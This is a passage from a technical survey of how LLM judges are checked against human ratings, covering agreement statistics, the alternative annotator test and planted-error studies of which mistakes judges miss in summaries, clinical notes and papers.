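$T_{both}$ is the number of pairs that are tied in both sets of scores. In the example with six translations, the first evaluator gets 0.93 and the second 0.60. A further step, called tie calibration, is meant to make the comparison fair to evaluators like Metric-X, which almost never give two texts exactly the same score. A program tries different thresholds, counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than the threshold, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. On the English–German data, GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 18 evaluators by tau-b, sixth by calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth by an older variant of tau that counts each of the evaluator's ties as a mistake.

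Calibrated accuracy should be reported with a baseline. On these data, an evaluator that gave every translation the same score would get 0.534, and the best real evaluator got 0.605. An evaluator that detects no errors can therefore appear to perform reasonably well if most texts are error-free. Deutsch and colleagues also define separate measures for tied and untied pairs. The most useful one for detecting masking is the share of pairs with different human scores that the evaluator ranks correctly, which is 0 for the constant evaluator.

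The threshold doesn't always work on new data. The one that suited Chinese–English translations from 2021, where 23% of the pairs were tied, did not suit those from 2022, where 41% were tied. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) add that ties are weaker evidence of equal quality on coarse scales. Two summaries that both get a 4 out of 5 may still differ in quality, whereas two translations with no marked errors are probably about equally good.

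### Yes-or-no verdicts

Often the judge only marks whether a text contains an error. Suppose human raters find errors in 10 of 100 summaries, and the judge flags two of those 10 and no others. The judge agrees with the raters on 92 summaries but misses eight of the 10 that contain errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall rates of flagging but assigned the flags at random. $p_e$ is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.884, so kappa is 0.036/0.116, or about 0.31. Most of the 92% agreement came from the many clean summaries.

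Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the texts. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can choose how to measure disagreement. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, they can use the squared difference, which makes alpha sensitive to errors that don't affect a correlation. The judge that was always two points too generous had a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human scores, but an alpha of only 0.59.

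Swapping the judge's and the human rater's labels doesn't change kappa or alpha. If the judge had flagged ten summaries and the human rater only two of those, kappa would still be 0.31, but the judge would have raised eight false alarms and missed no errors. Both statistics also depend on how common errors are.

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems when the true labels are known. It is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of clean texts passed (see section 2). The table compares three judges on the same 100 summaries.

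| Judge | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Flags two real errors | 2 | 0 | 92% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Flags freely | 8 | 9 | 89% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

By plain agreement, the judge that catches eight errors is the worst of the three. Kappa ranks the judges sensibly here, but it is hard to compare across data sets. If the third judge kept the same accuracy on flawed and on clean texts, and only one summary in 100 had an error, its kappa would fall to 0.12. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.85. (Section 5 reports both agreement and kappa for 21 judges.)

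*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for this statistic. Developers often use a judge to compare how often different systems make an error. If a system's true error rate is $x$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of the flawed texts and a share $f$ of the clean ones, the measured error rate is $tx + f(1-x)$. The measured difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by $t - f$. This factor, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the judge that catches two errors in ten and raises no false alarms, J is 0.2, so systems with error rates of 10% and 30% would appear to have rates of 2% and 6%.

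Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. In 75% of cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five systems. The figure was 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, a common score that leaves out correctly passed texts. They assume that a judge is equally accurate on every system's texts, which is false if it favours text from its own model family.

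Balanced accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit the task. In another example from the paper, 200 of 1,000 texts violate a rule. One judge catches 40 of them with no false alarms, and another catches 50 with 20 false alarms. The second judge has a slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, but a team that has to investigate every flag might well choose the first. Balanced accuracy works best with planted errors, because the researcher who inserts an error knows where it is. With ordinary human labels, what counts as a missed error depends on whose labels the researcher uses.

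### Individual texts and whole systems

A text-level correlation compares scores for individual texts. For a system-level correlation, researchers first average the scores of all the texts that each system wrote and then correlate the averages. Suppose three systems each summarise the same two meetings:

| System | Meeting 1: human / judge | Meeting 2: human / judge | Average: human / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
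| A | 8 / 5 | 4 / 7 | 6 / 6 |
| B | 7 / 4 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| C | 6 / 3 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 4 |

The system-level correlation is 1 because the judge scores every summary of the first meeting three points too low and every summary of the second three points too high, and these errors cancel out in the averages. The Pearson correlation over all six summaries is −0.48. This judge could rank the three systems, but someone who used it to choose which summaries to check by hand would choose the wrong ones.

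Even a "text-level" correlation can be calculated in several ways. Within each meeting, the judge puts the three summaries in the right order, so a correlation calculated per meeting and then averaged is also 1. Within each system, it puts the two summaries in the wrong order, so the average per system is −1. If a paper reports only "the correlation with human ratings", readers can't tell which calculation was used.

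Real evaluators show the same gap. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of dialogue systems by Mehri and Eskenazi in which system-level Spearman correlations were 1, while agreement on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

System-level correlations are also imprecise, because they rest on few systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied older metrics on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries from section 2, which covers 16 systems. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of one version of ROUGE with human ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be anything from useless to very good. The human ranking of the systems was also unstable. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth simulated repeating the evaluation with a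 different sample of 100 articles, the two human rankings had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Ranking is easy when some systems are very weak and others very strong, but developers usually want to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last. Recent summarization papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points. For systems that differed by less than that, the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human rankings was close to 0. LLM judges may do better, but a high correlation across systems of very different quality does not show that they do.

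Gao and colleagues compared twelve ways of calculating a correlation, which combined three statistics (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's) with four ways of grouping the texts. They applied these methods to 32 evaluators, including 18 LLM judges in different set-ups, on data from summarization, translation, dialogue and other tasks. On SummEval, no two methods ranked the evaluators identically, and changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing the statistic.

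They then split each data set in half at random, ranked the evaluators on both halves and measured how similar the rankings were. Pearson's correlation pooled over all texts was the most stable, with an average similarity of 0.774, and was also the best at telling evaluators apart. System-level Spearman and Kendall were the least stable, at about 0.485. These results are a good reason to use the pooled Pearson correlation for comparing judges, but they don't show that it is valid for every purpose. In the example with the two meetings, the pooled correlation is low because the judge misjudges the meetings relative to one another, which does not matter to someone choosing the best summary of one meeting.

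Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo score each text up to ten times and averaged the scores. Averaging more scores made the results finer and raised the correlations under six of the twelve methods, but Kendall's tau and the system-level correlations hardly changed. A modest gain in Pearson's or Spearman's correlation may therefore come from finer scores, as with G-Eval's weighted ratings, so it is weak evidence that the judge notices more errors.

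### The limit set by human disagreement

Even a perfect judge would not match human ratings perfectly, because people disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.74 between pairs of the three expert raters on SummEval. Suppose each expert's score is the summary's true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and equally large. A judge that always gave the true quality would then have a correlation of √0.74, or 0.86, with a single expert, and about 0.95 with the average of all three. The calculation fails if the experts share a bad habit, such as skimming long summaries, because they would then agree on wrong scores.

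The same correlation can therefore be good on one task and poor on another. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 on SummEval, well below the experts' 0.74. On a collection of prompts that people had rated for quality, its correlation was lower, at 0.47, but this was higher than the human raters' average correlation with each other, which was 0.41.

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test replaces the question of how high a correlation should be with a comparison between the judge and individual raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

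1. Set one human rater aside. For every text, calculate how close this rater's score is to the scores of the remaining raters, and do the same for the judge.
2. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. The researchers suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
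4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For example, three raters give a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it a 4. When the third rater is set aside, the judge matches the other two exactly and the third rater is two points away from them, so the judge wins. When the first rater is set aside instead, the judge and that rater tie because they gave the same score.

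None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on SummEval with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four scored examples. When the researchers tested each quality separately, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency.

SummEval also showed a weakness in the test. The average of the judge's shares from step 2 is meant for choosing between judges, and on most data sets it ranked them much as the traditional statistics did. On SummEval, the order was roughly reversed. Mistral-7B, a small model, had the lowest Pearson correlation (0.12) and the highest average share (0.62), while GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and an average share of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. If people give most summaries a similar high score, a judge that gives almost every summary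 that score will usually be close to them, even if it misses the few bad ones.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that also works when different people rated different texts, as in most crowdsourcing. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one of them at random with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes only if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that any loss of agreement is smaller than 10% of the human disagreement. A judge can therefore fail because the estimate is too uncertain, even when the measured agreement does not drop.

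The study covered 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and data set with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On SummEval, the human ratings had an alpha of 0.60. The effect of replacing one human rating with a model's differed even between recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings raised alpha to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54, a drop larger than the 0.04 allowed.

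A pass means that the judge is about as good as another rater from the same group. If that group often misses wrong names, a judge that also misses them can pass. The result is also unreliable if the raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the raters' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

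### Statistical models of judges and raters

Some researchers build a statistical model of how ratings come about and estimate the rater's faults as part of it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They assume that every text has a hidden quality $\theta$, and that the probability of a rating of at least $k$ is

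$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

The threshold $b_k$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of at least $k$, and $a$ determines how sharply its ratings respond to quality. With $a = 2$ and a threshold of 0.5 for a rating of 4, the probability of getting at least a 4 is 0.73 for a text with a quality of 1 and 0.27 for a text with a quality of 0.

The researchers give each judge the same texts with the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then use the fitted model to calculate two percentages. The first is how much the judge's use of the scale varies between the versions, which should be less than 10%. The second is how much of the variation in estimated quality is real and not estimation error, which should be at least 70%. For factual consistency on SummEval,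 GPT-4o met both standards, with 5% and 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash met only the first, with 7% and 55%, and GPT-4o-mini met only the second, with 92% and 88%. None of the seven judges met both standards on every quality and task.

These two figures require no human ratings, but the model estimates the quality $\theta$ from the judge's own ratings, so a judge that overlooks every wrong name in the same way under all four prompts would look reliable. To compare judges with people, Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. However, a judge that swapped the scores of the good and the bad summaries could have almost the same distribution as the human raters. Ordinary correlations are therefore still necessary, and those that Choi and colleagues report are mostly 0.2 to 0.5 for text.

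*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models pairwise comparisons, including the faults of both the human raters and the judge. Each pair of texts has a hidden preference $\theta$ and a tendency towards a tie. Each human rater has a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater reports a tie when text A is better. The judge has a position bias $\beta$, a tendency to favour whichever text comes first.

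Showing the judge every pair in both orders makes it possible to separate its preference from its position bias. The logarithm of the odds that it prefers A to B is $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when B does, where $\theta$ measures its preference for A and $\beta$ its bias toward the first position. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 for A in the first order and even in the second. Averaging the logarithms removes the bias and leaves odds of 2 to 1, so half of the apparent preference in the first order (on the logarithmic scale) came from position. In practice, judges give verdicts rather than odds, so the bias has to be estimated from many pairs. The raters must also be able to declare a tie, because forced choices do not show whether they had a real preference.

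The output for each pair is three probabilities, one each for A, B and a tie. On SummEval, people tended to disagree more on pairs with more uncertain results (Spearman correlation 0.40), so the probabilities could help decide which pairs need another human opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also used the model to predict the verdicts of raters whose labels they had withheld. Combining human labels with GPT-4o-mini's correctly predicted 65% of experts' verdicts, compared with 45% for a majority vote among the other human raters. For crowdworkers, the combination was right in only 42% of cases and the majority vote in 65%. Experts and crowdworkers apparently judged the summaries by different standards. No method of combining their ratings can match both groups, so anyone testing a judge has to decide which raters it should agree with.

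### Choosing a statistic

The right choice depends on what someone will do with the judge's output.

| Practical question | Suitable statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a certain error lower the score? | Average score change after planting the error, or point-biserial correlation if the errors occurred naturally | How common the error is |
| How many errors will the judge catch? | Share of errors flagged and share of clean texts passed, or balanced accuracy as a single figure | Share of flags that are false alarms |
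| Can we accept every summary above a pass mark? | Share of flawed summaries above the mark | Average difference from human scores |
| Which summaries should a person check first? | Spearman's or Kendall's correlation over individual texts | How the calculation treats ties |
| Which summary of this meeting is best? | Pairwise accuracy within each meeting, with credit for ties | Result of a judge that ties every pair |
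| Which summarization system is better? | System-level rank correlation over systems of similar quality | Confidence interval |
| Do several raters, human or not, apply the same standard? | Krippendorff's alpha, or Cohen's kappa for two raters and simple labels | How often each rater uses each label |
| Can the judge replace one of our raters? | Alternative annotator test, or AltRA-Test if different people rated different texts | Agreement among the human raters |
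| Would a trivial change to the prompt alter the scores? | Item response model | Accuracy on known errors |
| Which comparisons are too uncertain to settle automatically? | Probabilities from a model such as BayesJudge | Which group of people the model predicts |

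## Which errors do judges fail to catch, and why?

Human ratings show that a judge disagrees with people about a summary, but they seldom show which of the summary's faults the judge missed. To test whether a judge notices a particular kind of mistake, researchers add it to the text.

### The planted-error test

To test a judge, a researcher adds one error to a good text, for example by changing "Anna decided to move the launch" to "Ben decided to move the launch". The judge then scores both versions separately. If the score doesn't fall, the judge has missed the error. Nothing else differs between the versions, so the test avoids the weakness of the correlations in section 1.

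A judge that marks down every altered text would pass this test, so a good design also includes harmless edits. For example, "Anna postponed the launch until 14 April" should score as well as "Anna moved the launch to 14 April". If a judge lowers its score for 60% of the planted errors and 50% of the harmless edits, the errors themselves account for only 10 of the 60 percentage points. This difference is Youden's J from section 3, with harmless edits in place of clean texts.

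Some studies instead report a win rate, which is an average over pairs of texts. A pair counts as 1 if the faulty version scores lower, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 if the faulty version scores higher. If 30 of 100 faulty versions score lower, 60 score the same and 10 score higher, the win rate is 0.60. A judge that scores at random averages 0.5, and a judge that scores both texts in every pair equally also gets 0.5.

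### FBI, a test from 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents a large test of this kind, called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered its answers as instructed, and graduate students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 have harmless edits, such as paraphrases. The other 1,884 contain errors from 22 categories in four groups: long-form writing (misspellings, events in the wrong order), facts (a wrong name or number), instructions (an ignored format) and reasoning (a miscalculation).

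The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, a Gemini model, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, which was trained specifically to judge text. All are now several generations old. They were given no source text, so they had to recognise false statements from their own knowledge. The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the prompt asked for or supplied | Long-form errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits that affected the score |
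|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| A score and an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| The same, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| The same, with a rubric for one named quality | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 3% |
| The same, with the original answer as a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

When asked only for a score and an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged for more than half of the errors in every group except reasoning. The other three judges given this prompt did worse on factual errors, missing between 73% and 95% of them.

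Adding a rubric, which describes what each score means, seems to have made GPT-4-Turbo much worse at catching errors. The rubrics' scale of 1 to 3 may be part of the reason, since a single wrong date may not be worth a whole point. But it can't explain most of the misses, because the results improved only slightly when Doddapaneni and colleagues extended the scale to 5.

The harmless edits suggest that GPT-4-Turbo also caught fewer errors with the rubric because its scores changed less often, whatever the edit. Harmless edits affected the score in 4% of cases with the rubric, compared with 29% with the plain prompt. Subtracting these figures from the shares of factual errors caught leaves 23 percentage points with the rubric (27 minus 4) and 17 without it (46 minus 29). For reasoning, the gaps are 63 points with the rubric and 46 without it, and for long-form writing they are 11 and 14. By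 this measure, the rubric did not generally make GPT-4-Turbo worse at telling an error from a paraphrase. The measure is rough because the harmless edits come from all kinds of answers, so they don't match any one group of errors.

The last row needs a similar correction. When the judge had the original answer as a reference, Doddapaneni and colleagues counted an error as missed only if the altered answer got full marks. That definition favours a judge that rarely gives full marks. Llama 3 70B marked down 99% of the answers with factual errors, which looks almost perfect, but it also marked down 87% of the answers with harmless edits, a gap of 12 points. GPT-4-Turbo marked down 89% and 37% respectively, a gap of 52 points, so it was less strict but much better at distinguishing factual errors from harmless edits.

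A reference did help GPT-4-Turbo, but this one was unusually good. It was the same answer without the error, so the judge could find the error by comparing the two. A team checking a meeting summary has no corrected copy to compare it with.

GPT-4-Turbo often rated a long-form answer and a version of it containing an error as equally good, even when shown both side by side. Across 528 such pairs, each judged in both orders with a plain prompt, it preferred the original in 141, rated the two equally good in 318, and changed its verdict when the order was reversed in 69. It never preferred the faulty version in both orders.

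Miss rates also differ widely between the categories within each group. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 10% of the incoherent passages but 75% of the chronological errors and 80% of the misspellings. In reasoning, it missed 23% of the miscalculations and 44% of the errors where the working was correct and only the final answer was wrong. It may have followed the correct working and given too little attention to the final answer.

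### Errors that a judge notices but doesn't penalise

The judge may have mentioned some of these errors in its explanation without changing its score (the "unpenalised" errors of Section 1). Doddapaneni and colleagues took the explanations for faulty answers that had scored the same as the originals, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo check whether each one reported a mistake. Counting the mistakes it found improved the detection rate only marginally. As far as GPT-3.5-Turbo could tell, then, most of the errors that didn't affect the score weren't mentioned in the explanation either.

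*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found a larger share in a small sample. Six judges checked actions rather than prose, using records of AI agents that looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs in a simulated hospital system. Of these records, 416 contained a planted error. In an exploratory review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine explanations acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record.

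A program could recover such errors by searching the judges' explanations for reported mistakes. The scoring methods in section 2 that deduct points for every error a judge lists could also recover them. Neither method helps with an error the judge never mentions.

### Newer judges and dialogue summaries

FBI contains no summaries, and its planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make on their own. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and human annotators marked the mistakes. Each judge then received a conversation, its summary, and a definition of one error type with examples, and decided whether each sentence of the summary contained that error. To find skipped turns, the judge instead decided whether the summary mentioned each turn of the conversation.

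The table gives the balanced accuracy for whole summaries, where guessing would get 50%.

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| A speaker's claim presented as fact | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| Added explanation or background | 73% | 73% | 64% | 64% |
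| Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Details linked to the wrong items | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Invented remark | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |

The error in the Ben summary belongs in the "wrong speaker" row, where GPT-5's accuracy was 71%. If it was equally accurate on faulty and correct summaries, it missed about three in ten of these errors and wrongly flagged about three in ten summaries without one. These conversations had only two speakers and at most 20 turns, so long meetings with many speakers are probably harder to judge.

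All four judges performed close to chance at detecting changes of meaning, such as an exaggeration or a question reported as a statement. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated changes that the annotators counted as errors. In that case, some of the apparent misses are disagreements about how exact a summary should be. Most types of hallucination occurred in 15% to 30% of the summaries, or roughly 30 to 60 cases each, so a difference of a few points in these results means little.

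The DIAL-SUMMER results look better than FBI's for facts about who spoke and in what order. But comparing the two studies doesn't measure progress between 2024 and 2026, because the DIAL-SUMMER judges had the source and knew which type of error to look for, while GPT-4-Turbo in FBI had neither advantage.

### Errors that the prompt doesn't ask about

A judge can miss a mistake because its instructions direct its attention elsewhere. Medical benchmarks often score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor. The judge checks each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

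Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether such scores respond to clinical errors. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, and a second model planted a single error in each answer without reference to the rubric. The 13 error types included a wrong dose, an invented study and a treatment unsafe for the patient. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

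On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The highest win rate was 0.599, on HealthBench, where clinicians had written the criteria. The original answer won a majority of the pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors the scores reflected least, although the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version.

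The judge may have recognised that the dose was wrong but tied the answers because it had no criterion under which to mark it down. Farrow and colleagues tested the role of the criteria on another set of 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, with rubrics that mostly checked specific facts. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, the win rate on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. This is good experimental evidence that missing criteria cause missed errors, but nobody can write a criterion in advance for every fact a model might invent.

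Checking the answer's own claims avoids that problem. Farrow and colleagues took 380 faulty answers that had tied with their originals, had a model split them into claims, and searched for evidence on each claim. The extracted claims included the planted error in 88.7% of the answers, and the method flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors. The method suits meeting summaries better than medical answers, because the evidence for every claim in a summary should be in one transcript.

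### Finding the faulty passage

A judge can give a faulty text a low score for the wrong reason. Asking the judge to point to the error shows whether it found the right one and shows a human checker where to look.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) set this task using 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers. In each version, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. Some papers appear twice, with a different error from each model. Five judges each read the whole paper and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, most serious first. An answer counted as correct if any listed passage matched part of the planted error.

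| Judge | Found with first passage | Found within first 3 | Found within first 10 | Typical number of passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 leads when up to ten passages count, partly because it makes more guesses. The judges are much closer together when only their first three guesses count. A reviewer who checked GPT-5's guesses would typically read nine passages per paper and still miss the planted error in six papers out of ten.

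These rates are low by design. The model that planted an error also tried to find it in a fresh session, told that someone had broken a claim in the paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. This check removed about half of the errors that reached it, and an earlier filter had already removed the ones that looked easy. FLAWS therefore measures performance on hard errors, and its 39% is a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would find an ordinary mistake. The judges are also from 2025, and the strongest current models may do better.

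Results from a single study show more clearly that locating an error is harder than detecting one. When Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 about hallucinations in general, its balanced accuracy was 66% for whole summaries and 59% for individual sentences. For wrong speakers, the two figures were almost equal, at 71% and 70%. For turns in the wrong order, they were 78% and 65%. A wrong order is harder to locate than a wrong name because it depends on how sentences relate, and usually involves two of them.

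Judges also have difficulty naming the type of error. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), judges compared two conversations about the same document, one of which had a flaw in a single turn. They had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The weakest of the 21 judges used the label "evasion" too often, exceeding its true share by almost 42 percentage points. But the ranking of the judges hardly changed when they no longer had to identify the type of flaw (Spearman correlation 0.968). Developers can therefore probably do without error labels if they only want to choose the best judge, but they need them to learn which errors a summarizer makes.

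### Why omissions are hard to see

A judge can notice that a summary names the wrong person by looking for the name in the transcript. When a summary omits something, it contains nothing to look up, so the judge has to go through the source, decide what matters and check whether the summary includes it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this explanation on clinical notes that record what a doctor and a patient said. The task is close to summarizing a meeting, since the judge compares a short text with a transcript. Every usable clinician-written note that the researchers audited disagreed with its transcript in some important way, so they had models extract the facts from each transcript and used those facts to repair the notes. They then made 500 pairs of notes, including 298 in which one note lacked a fact that the other contained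 and 202 in which one note had an added or altered statement.

Eight judge designs scored the notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the faulty note always scored lower, they reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When judges had only one note and no complete copy to compare it with, as they would outside a test, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones.

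Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges. Rewording the prompt, taking a vote among several verdicts and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges reported a problem, but did not make them usefully better at recognising omissions. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one, which turned the search for omissions into a series of yes-or-no questions. FineSurE's key-fact check in section 2 works in much the same way. About a third of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from answering a separate question about each fact.

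This explanation of a blind spot is the best supported in any of these studies, because it predicted which remedies would fail and which would work. Even the remedy that worked missed most of the notes with omissions. A single-call version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. A version with separate calls flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and named the missing fact. Both versions failed when the note stated the same fact again under another heading.

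GPT-5's 83% for skipped turns in *DIAL-SUMMER* fits the explanation because Ramnath and colleagues had the judges ask about every turn separately, which turned the search for omissions into a list of checks. The other three judges got only 55% to 64% with the same procedure, so splitting up the task doesn't guarantee a good result. Ghafouri's judges, like GPT-5, did well on an omission, flagging 95% of the records that lacked a required laboratory check. A judge can infer the missing check from a drug order that depends on the test result, whereas a meeting summary rarely makes it obvious that Ben's objection is missing.

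Physicians in an earlier planted-error study, cited by Fox and colleagues, caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors, so omissions are not necessarily hard for every reader. Fox and colleagues also cite a proposal that models have difficulty with omissions because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. The experiments with clinical notes are consistent with that idea but don't test it, because they changed the judges' tasks, not how the models work.

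Access to the source helps judges catch other errors too. When Ghafouri's judges saw only the agents' final answers, they could not tell faulty records from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct ones as unsafe. Adding the hospital system's responses to the list of the agents' actions widened the gap between the flagging rates for faulty and correct records by 39 percentage points. The gap widened by 64 points for misreported values, because the judges could then compare those values with the system's responses.

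### Does good writing hide mistakes?

It seems plausible that LLM judges miss more errors when the prose is polished, and section 2 described a related preference for predictable wording. In a 2025 study, language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, and LLM judges often gave different marks from the official examiners. This could be because the judges overrated well-written but legally weak answers or because their knowledge of Polish law was poor, and the difference in marks doesn't show which.

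Planted-error studies show that judges miss mistakes in fluent text, but these studies can't show that fluency is the cause, because the versions with and without the error are equally well written. FBI's results on writing errors are mixed. GPT-4-Turbo caught 90% of the incoherent passages, which suggests that it detects errors that disrupt reading, but it missed most of the misspellings, which also make a text less polished.

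Ghafouri's study comes closer to an experiment on persuasion. All the judges saw the agent's actions and the hospital data, and some also saw the agent's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not improve the results overall. For misreported values, it reduced the gap between the flagging rates for faulty and correct records by 18 percentage points. The judges may have dropped an objection because the agent's account was plausible, or they may have trusted a false value because the reasoning repeated it. In either case, the effect comes from the content of the reasoning, not from how well it is written.

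To test directly whether good prose hides errors from judges, researchers could insert the same error into a polished and a clumsy version of one summary and compare how far each score falls. Without such a test, the claim is reasonable but unproven.

### Does a judge share the writer's blind spots?

When a model judges its own summary, the misunderstanding that caused an error might also keep it from noticing the error. The small maths test in section 1 doesn't show whether this happens, because the wrong answers themselves seem to have misled GPT-4.

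FLAWS partly tests whether a judge misses the same errors every time. Its filter removed every planted error that GPT-5 had found in the papers GPT-5 itself had altered. If GPT-5's blind spots were fixed, it should have found almost none of the remaining errors. Instead, it found 31% of them within ten passages, more than any other judge did on the same papers. The second attempt was somewhat easier because Xi and colleagues accepted looser matches, but the result still suggests that many misses are due to chance and that another attempt can catch them.

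All five judges also found a smaller share of the errors that survived GPT-5's filter than of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro planted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found 15.5% of GPT-5's errors and 25% of Gemini's. Either GPT-5 plants subtler errors or it filtered out more of the easy ones. If the errors were hard only for GPT-5, other models would not have found fewer of them.

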